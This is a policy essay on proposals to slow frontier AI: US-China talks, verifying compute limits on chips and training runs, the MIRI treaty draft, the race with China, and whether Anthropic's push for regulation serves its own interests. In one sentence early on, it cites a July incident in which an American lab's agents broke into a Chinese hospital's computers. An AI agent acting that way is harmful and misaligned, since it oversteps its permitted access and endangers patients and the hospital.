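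President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements match closely except in vocabulary. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's State Council still called it AI in its own statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the American one.

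The channel would not slow development, but it could be useful in an incident like the one in July. If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might think the American government was responsible, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. Berkowitz points out, though, that neither side has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each would have to tell the other.

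Trump and Xi differed on AI regulation. Trump said he would leave advanced AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Xi called for AI to stay under human control. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said their summit had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written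 statement released after the talks.

If Bessent is right, the United States and China have widened a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But an agreement about military decisions doesn't limit how capable AI becomes, and nothing either government has announced would delay a training run.

### How could anyone check?

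Inspectors checking whether a country was keeping a promise to slow down would probably start with chips. Frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and record where they go. They would then check the data centres that house the chips, which are large, give off a lot of heat and use a lot of electricity. Finally, they would have to find out what the chips were doing.

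| What inspectors check | How they could check it | How someone could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Factory records and serial numbers | Smuggle chips or build an undeclared factory |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use and visits | Spread chips over many small sites |
| Training runs | Computer records, inspectors on site and devices on the chips | Disguise training as service to customers |
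| Research | Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Keep a small team's discovery secret |

The checks get harder towards the bottom of the table. A warehouse full of chips is difficult to hide from a satellite, but from outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

Training a model and serving customers used to be easier to tell apart inside a data center. Many newer training methods have a model attempt a problem many times, then adjust it according to which attempts worked. The attempts use the chips in the same way as serving customers does, so an inspector would have to detect the adjustments, which may be a small part of the work.

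Recursive self-improvement is even harder to police. If a company uses ten thousand copies of an existing model to design the next one, none of those copies is being trained. A treaty that limited only training could miss the process that worries Clark most, at least until the company tried to train the model the copies had designed.

Favaro and Clark thought a slowdown would be harder to verify than arms control. Their June essay used the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. American inspectors spent years at the gate of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, checking what came out. A missile is large and has one purpose, and a country that destroys one has to build another to replace it. Chips, by contrast, have many lawful uses, and someone can copy a finished model onto a few hard drives.

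Still, in one respect AI is easier to monitor than the comparison with missiles suggests. A country can hide a finished missile in a forest, but a large training run needs a lot of power and cooling throughout. Small-scale cheating may be much easier than cheating with missiles, but cheating at the scale of today's largest data centres may not be.

### A treaty on paper

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods, has drafted an agreement that shows what full verification might involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop dangerous progress altogether, possibly for decades. This is far stricter than pacing,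 and Amodei hasn't proposed anything like it.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Anthropic's June framework. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The upper limit would have ruled out models that already existed in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as much computing power as the limit allows.

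The coalition would first find existing chips through purchase records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. It would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some inspections and allow a wider range of safe uses.

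The limit on chips is so low because small clusters could be secretly linked to break the ban. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a single cluster of that size isn't much of a threat. Ten such clusters could do it in six months if linking them wasted no time. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do it in about seven hours, so monthly visits wouldn't be enough.

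The lower limit is weaker because sixteen chips could reach 10²² operations in about 18 days, so someone could carry out a run that needs approval without owning enough chips to attract an inspector. Better training methods would make such runs more dangerous each year. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better methods, which would mean policing scientists' work as well as the use of chips.

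They are open about the costs. The agreement would:

- give up useful things that more capable AI could do;
- create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does;
- end the American lead in AI;
- expose sensitive information to inspectors;
- cost industry and financial markets money.

They also admit that governments don't yet have the political will for it. Their case depends on the size of the danger. A global system of inspection and censored research may seem reasonable to someone who accepts a one in ten chance of human extinction, but someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand will see little to justify it.

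A pacing agreement would intrude less on research than a ban on large training runs, but it might be harder to verify. Inspectors enforcing a ban have to find out whether a large run took place. Under a pacing agreement, they would have to allow large runs and make the same disputed judgements about capabilities and safety as a domestic regulator, though a fixed waiting period would avoid some of them.

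### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

The most common objection to a slowdown is that Chinese companies would overtake American ones. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. Meserole told Congress that American models used to be 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and are now 4 to 6 months ahead. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar gap, 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, between the hacking abilities of closed and open-weight models.

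A country, like a single company, can gain only about as much time as its lead, whether it slows down or stops. Suppose American companies are five months ahead and halve their speed, while Chinese companies continue at the Americans' original pace. The Chinese companies catch up after ten months. In that time the Americans make five months of progress, so they gain five months for safety work, the same as if they had stopped completely.

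But China's pace probably depends partly on America's. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to help build Kimi K3. If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would have less to copy. If, hypothetically, their pace fell to 60% of its former level, a five-month lead would last a little over eight months.

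American companies could also slow the release of new models more than their development. In a forthcoming report, Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress considers whether limiting new models to trusted partners could rebuild some of America's lead over China, because Chinese developers couldn't distil models without access to them. This would work only if several American companies did it together, since access to any one comparable model might be enough for distillation. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a slowdown meant to keep America ahead, too.

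China is much further behind in computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The estimate compares two sites, not the countries' total capacity, but it suggests that a Chinese company would struggle to match the largest American training runs soon.

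A shortage of chips matters more as AI takes over research. Clever staff can make up for a shortage, but AI researchers need chips to run, so a company with a fourteenth of the computing power could run only about a fourteenth as many copies of a similar model. But China needn't stay this far behind. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, although serving customers is easier than training a frontier model.

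Another reply is that a lead is worth having only if the leader can control what it builds. A dangerous system developed in California could harm Americans as much as one developed in Beijing, and someone could steal it and take it to Beijing. This is a strong argument against racing regardless of the risk, but it is less persuasive to someone who thinks American companies are likely to keep control of their systems and Chinese companies are not.

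On balance, the American lead over China looks large enough for a delay of a few months but too small for one of two years. Scher and colleagues similarly estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They thought even an agreement between the two countries would fail within a couple of years if nobody enforced it in other countries.

### Can Washington keep export controls and get a deal?

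The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* says that in June Amodei described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that use supply chains and export controls to separate themselves from autocracies. By September he also wanted democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones where possible. He said pacing needn't sacrifice the American lead.

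If the United States and China both stopped developing frontier AI tomorrow, the United States would keep the better models and far more computing power. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a slowdown was another way of holding their country back. The Banks–Schiff bill would do little to reassure them, because the first risk it lists is that China or another named country will steal, distil, train or deploy AI in a way that threatens American security.

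Arms control has been combined with trade restrictions before. The United States and its allies kept strict controls on technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the negotiations on the 1987 missile treaty and after its signing. But that treaty left both countries with no missiles of the kind it covered. An AI slowdown would leave the United States ahead of China unless China could catch up before its own limit took effect, which Washington would be unlikely to accept.

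Export controls lengthen the American lead, which gives American companies more time to slow down, but they also complicate verification. They encourage smuggling and push China to make its own chips, and foreign inspectors would find smuggled and Chinese-made chips harder to trace than chips Nvidia had sold openly.

Washington could offer to relax its chip export controls in return for inspections, for example by allowing sales only to data centres that foreign inspectors can monitor. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to encourage other countries to join their proposed agreement. China would gain computing power it can't easily buy now, and the United States would know where the chips were. But China could expel the inspectors and keep the chips. Washington could limit that risk by selling the chips in small batches and stopping if inspectors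 lost access, but its lead would still shrink from the first delivery.

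## Does the call serve Anthropic's own interests?

Jack Clark has a large financial stake in how governments regulate AI, since most of his $15.5 billion fortune is presumably in Anthropic shares. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave him about $3 billion. People are therefore right to ask what he gains by calling for rules that would also bind his competitors.

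Some critics accuse Anthropic of trying to shut out smaller companies, or of promoting its product before selling shares. Others accept that Clark and Amodei are sincere but don't think leading AI companies should decide how fast AI is developed. Others complain that Anthropic asks for far too little while helping to create the danger it describes.

### Would the rules shut out smaller companies?

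Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Even strict rules can help a big company, because the fixed cost of complying may ruin a small competitor while the big company can easily afford it.

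Something similar happened with toys after a 2008 law made outside testing compulsory. Small toy makers, some of them working at home, complained that the tests could cost more than they would earn from a short run of toys. Yet in 2009 the Consumer Product Safety Commission let Mattel, whose recalls had helped bring about the law, do the tests in several of its own laboratories, which small makers could not afford to run. Congress eased the rules for very small makers in 2011.

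David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the same accusation in October 2025. Clark had just published a speech arguing that some fear of AI was appropriate, and Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A year later, Sacks posted that some ideas in Anthropic's leaked bill could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover "most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post).

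Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that the motive is financial, because unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company can't afford for AI to stop being an oligopoly.

The size thresholds in the actual laws and proposals are a fair test of the charge:

| Rule or proposal | Training operations | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | More than 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million |
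| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | None |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | More than 10²⁵ | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion |

Sacks is right that computing power alone is a poor way to identify the largest AI developers. Performing 10²⁵ operations takes an H100 chip about 7 million hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price will keep falling. But Anthropic's June framework has a second condition, a revenue threshold, that would exempt nearly all start-ups. Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Anthropic for business customers, reported annualised revenue of about $240 million at the end of 2025, less than half the threshold.

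The framework would be hardest on companies that have just grown large enough to compete. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 4% of its revenue on it. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would spend about 0.03%. Lawmakers could remove much of Anthropic's advantage by phasing in the duties as a company grows.

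Size thresholds help developers of open-weight models less. Those large enough to be covered may be unable to follow some of the rules, because they can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so it could comply easily, and it would also gain if free competitors disappeared. There is a real safety reason to treat open models differently, since anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, but Anthropic's commercial interest and its safety argument are hardest to separate on this issue.

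Amodei answered Sacks in October 2025 by pointing out that Anthropic has tens of thousands of start-ups as customers, so damaging them would make no sense. That is a good answer for start-ups that build products on Claude, but it doesn't cover those that want to replace Claude.

In September 2026 Sacks made a different argument. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" or for an approval process that would replace product liability. Amodei's November principles partly answer this, because they would leave companies liable even if they had followed the rules. Sacks also ignores the antitrust problem when he suggests that the companies simply agree to stop.

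Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, is often grouped with Sacks, but his complaint is that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" shouldn't be in charge of making AI safe, according to The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026). Clark said much the same in Bangkok a month later. Gomez sells a rival product and Sacks invests in technology companies, so neither is a neutral judge of Anthropic's motives.

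### Was the warning timed for the share sale?

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales. Three days later, on Newsnight, Clark asked for a brake pedal for AI. His Bangkok panel took place ten days before the company published the prospectus. The shares began trading on 19 November, and the Associated Press put the base offering at about $81 billion, the largest on record.

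Clark's warnings could be read, unkindly, as advertising. Someone who believes that AI will soon build itself may pay more for shares in a company close to making that happen, and Clark's figures on how much code Claude writes could be used to market it. Safety is also a selling point. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising how seriously it takes safety.

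The timing is weaker evidence of self-interest than it seems. The process lasted nearly six months, so almost anything Clark said in the second half of 2026 would have fallen within it, and he had been asking for regulation since at least January 2024. Lawyers also tend to advise companies to say little in public before a share sale, because regulators can treat enthusiastic statements as illegal promotion. Asking for the government to have the power to take the company's product off the market would also be an unusual way to promote its shares.

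The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). It mentions concerns, some from inside Anthropic, that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a passage that *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes at length.

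The warnings in Anthropic's S-1 are weak evidence of sincerity. A company that has warned investors about a danger is harder to sue if that danger occurs, so Anthropic's lawyers have good reason to list human extinction alongside ordinary risks such as losing key staff. The wording is also mild by Anthropic's standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, recalls that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic left that estimate out of the filing, which suggests that it did not mean the warnings to excite investors.

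Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. That is mostly because securities law focuses on risks to investors. He wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public, which is close to the mandatory disclosure Clark wants.

Anthropic's filing for investors is more revealing. In it, the company acknowledged that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier AI, and that its models' abilities may grow faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz thinks the filing shows that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic won't limit the pace of its work unilaterally, apart from letting in the evaluators. That conclusion was slightly too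 strong, because a month later Amodei announced a delay to the next model's training.

Anthropic has also committed to spending between $750 billion and $800 billion on computing power, depending on whose total one uses, which is about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Anthropic therefore needs to grow quickly, so a real slowdown would hurt it, and asking for one is riskier than it looks. But for the same reason, it will be tempted to settle for a slowdown that changes little in practice. And if every company slowed by the same amount, Anthropic's current models would stay near the top for longer and have more time to earn back their cost.

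Anthropic has a purely commercial reason to support some regulation. According to one of the risk factors, a serious accident involving any company's AI could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that would harm Anthropic even if its own models were not at fault. A sensible investor in Anthropic would therefore want OpenAI and Meta to test their models properly. This commercial interest alone can explain support for testing, disclosure and security rules. It explains support for a compulsory waiting period less well, because the wait would delay Anthropic's research even in a year without accidents.

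### Should the leader of a race set its speed?

Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it is a mistake to let the AI industry shape its own regulation, whatever its leaders intend. He believes that Amodei has a conscience and agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Anthropic is winning that competition, and Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way.

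He goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Anthropic's June framework would let the government block a model and fine its developer, and Clark has said that companies shouldn't make these decisions alone. Noah (2026) makes the complaint more carefully in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, arguing that Trump is foolish to think no regulation is necessary, but that the public shouldn't leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

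A company that knows more about its technology than lawmakers do can shape, and even draft, the laws that regulate it, although lawmakers make the final decision and everyone acts in good faith. In January 2024, Clark told Axios that on visits to Washington he was "made uneasy by how much information we have about this technology" compared with lawmakers. In 2026, congressional offices working on AI bills asked Anthropic for legislative text, and Anthropic supplied it.

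The best remedy is for governments to employ people who can understand frontier models without a company's help. Clark also asked for this in 2024, when he called for ample funding for the federal standards agency and the American AI Safety Institute. A company that hoped to keep officials ignorant would be very unlikely to make that request. But Karpf's point about salaries applies to public bodies as well as private evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects evaluators who do similar work for a fifth of that to eventually apply for jobs there.

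Anthropic's corporate structure is only a weak answer to him. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated purpose and the people it affects as well as shareholders' financial interests. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, chooses a majority of the board. But a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

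This arrangement protects Anthropic from impatient shareholders, so Clark and his fellow founders are unusually free to slow down. If Anthropic races, its seven unelected founders will have chosen to, and they won't be able to blame shareholders.

### Is Anthropic asking for too little?

Several people who take the danger of AI as seriously as Clark does think Anthropic is part of that danger. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the company in September. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down*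 (2026) describes a series of former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who say the companies can't be trusted on safety.

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, published a piece titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice directly contradicts what Anthropic has always told recruits, that they can do more for safety inside a leading company than outside it.

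It is hard to know who is right about this. Careful staff help build more capable models and improve their employer's reputation. But if they all left, the company would still have its chips and its models, and less careful people would be running them. Departures would probably do the most good if there were enough of them to slow the work or alarm the public. Coxon's resignation did attract attention, and it led Evan Hubinger, who runs alignment science at Anthropic and has stayed, to say he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. So people who leave and people who stay may not disagree much about the danger.

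Nathan Calvin of Encode made the case against Anthropic in a list of nine items, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Four are about speed: the company has a team designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion in computing power, spends heavily on using AI to accelerate AI research, and has Claude "leading" 26% of its AI development tasks. Calvin also included Anthropic's comment, after the White House Accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the first four were ordinary business and came before his call for pacing. That is true, but it tends to support Calvin's complaint that speeding up AI is Anthropic's ordinary business.

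Amodei answered with his own list of actions that had helped safety and cost Anthropic money. It includes strong safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to Claude Mythos, a refusal to sell to Chinese companies and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases.

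The dispute with the Pentagon may have cost Anthropic the most. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute is good evidence that the company is willing to lose a large customer over a principle. But that principle concerns how people use AI, and a company can hold to it while building more capable models as fast as it can.

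Sacks thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation, and Mowshowitz thinks it wants too little. Their disagreement doesn't show that Anthropic has the balance about right, because a badly designed rule could burden smaller competitors and still do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

### What did Clark and Anthropic want before June 2026?

Clark has supported regulation since at least January 2024, when he told Axios that "having government regulation is essential" because a bad accident would set the industry back by decades, "and we can't afford that". Anthropic's lawyers put much the same commercial worry in the prospectus nearly three years later. He also warned against "perfect, intricate regulatory regimes" when Washington had almost no AI regulation in place. He wanted AI to become "boring", with uniform tests like those in other industries, which is the same idea as the toy certificates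 he discussed in Bangkok.

Anthropic was much more hesitant when California tried to pass a law that year. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. In a July 2024 letter to the legislature, Anthropic said it would support the bill only if lawmakers amended it. It wanted them to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and limit the state's power to act before harm occurred to cases such as an imminent catastrophe.

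Lawmakers made many of the changes. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic wasn't certain of this. Clark shared the letter online and said it wasn't an endorsement. Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Nobody can say whether a more supportive letter would have prevented the veto, but Anthropic had the chance to back a binding law and supported it only weakly.

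Clark still had doubts the following spring. He wrote in his newsletter that nobody would regret the measures he had promoted, such as building up outside evaluators, but that they almost certainly wouldn't be enough if powerful AI arrived in 2026 or 2027. He worried that stronger measures, including compulsory testing before release, would slow progress for nothing if it arrived later. This dilemma helps explain why he sounded so much more impatient in October 2026, when he no longer had to guess whether AI would advance quickly.

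In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. Clark posted that Anthropic had no official position, but he complained that the bill could impose fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies. The bill's sponsors replied that it didn't apply to small companies. Their argument was stronger, since the bill covered only developers that had spent very large sums on training, with a main threshold of $100 million. Anthropic was one of the companies that would have faced the fines, which weakens Clark's concern for small companies as evidence against the capture charge. When Governor Hochul signed a weaker version in December, Anthropic welcomed it.

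The company's record that year was better elsewhere. In June, Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in *The New York Times*, while much of the industry supported it. In September, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which Clark called a solid blueprint, though he would have preferred a federal standard. Anthropic's announcement, *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53* (2025), pointed out that the law would require what it and other leading developers already did, so compliance would cost it little. The endorsement hurt the company more politically, as Sacks's attack showed a month later. Amodei now says Anthropic argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed.

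Clark calls for robust regulation, but Anthropic has loosened its own safety commitments. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models. In May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its next level of models to no longer cover threats from sophisticated insiders. Days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that standard. The third version of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause on its own. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't help anyone while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy did add regular risk reports and more outside review.

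Clark asked for a brake pedal less than four months after that decision. A defender would say Anthropic had understood the collective action problem and moved its promise to the only place it could work, in rules for everyone. A critic would say Anthropic gave up a brake it controlled and then asked for one it knew it probably wouldn't get. Both accounts fit the dates, but the May 2025 change fits the critic's better, because rivals' behaviour doesn't explain why Anthropic's own insiders had become less of a threat.

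The record shows Anthropic asking governments for steadily more while promising less on its own. The danger grew over those years, which would explain why it asked for more if the company is sincere. Anthropic also became far richer and went from trailing OpenAI to leading the field, so it could more easily afford to comply with strict rules and had more to gain from them.

### Does the motive matter?

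A rule can be good even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and it resisted limits on them for years. In 1986, when it was well placed to sell the substitutes, it began to support international limits. Countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol the next year, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

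Clark's financial interest likewise doesn't affect the merits of his requests. Outside testing would be just as good at finding dangerous models, and Congress would have the same reasons to require it, if Cohere had proposed it. Motive matters more where people have to take Anthropic's word for something, such as how close its models are to building their successors, or what it has redacted from a report. It also matters in the details of regulation, because a company that wants to look responsible while giving up little will praise regulation in general and then weaken the definitions, the penalties or the power to enforce them.

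Much of the evidence people cite can't settle the question, because a sincere company and a calculating one would both fill a prospectus with warnings and endorse a law they already complied with.

In *An open letter to Dario*, software engineer Jake Gold (2026) proposes a test that has this flaw. He believes Amodei is sincere and asks him to support a law requiring open weights for any model a company offers to the public. The law would certainly cost Anthropic a lot. Developers would also have less reason to spend billions on a model if competitors could copy it on the day of its release. But someone who is honestly afraid of AI-designed weapons would refuse to give everyone a copy of Claude that they could strip of its safeguards, so Gold would learn nothing from Amodei's refusal.

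Better evidence would come from cases where safety and profit point in different directions:

- **Rules that hit the leader hardest.** A limit on the computing power each company may use for AI research would bind Anthropic more tightly than a smaller rival. The company's support for one would be hard to explain as self-interest.
- **Private lobbying.** What a company asks for when it doesn't expect an audience is more informative than its essays. The leaked bill was a rare look at this, and it resembled Anthropic's position of July 2024 more than its public position of June 2026: the government could stop a model only if a catastrophe was imminent.
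- **Promises under pressure.** Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research will mean more if the company keeps to it after a competitor overtakes it.

Anthropic has already lost some credibility on the second test. Suppose someone thought the company was equally likely to be sincere or merely strategic, and that a strategic company was twice as likely as a sincere one to circulate such a weak draft. They should now put the chance that Anthropic is sincere at one in three. If they believe Amodei's explanation that he hadn't read the draft, they should move part of the way back toward one in two.

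Clark's call may be both sincere and strategic. People find it easy to believe things that make them rich, and Clark could honestly believe that what is good for Anthropic is good for the world. His sincerity wouldn't show whether he was right. Outsiders could judge that better if they could see what Anthropic asks lawmakers to change. Federal lobbying reports name the bills that a company has lobbied on but not the side it took. Clark made Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 public in 2024, and the company could also publish every amendment it proposes to Congress.
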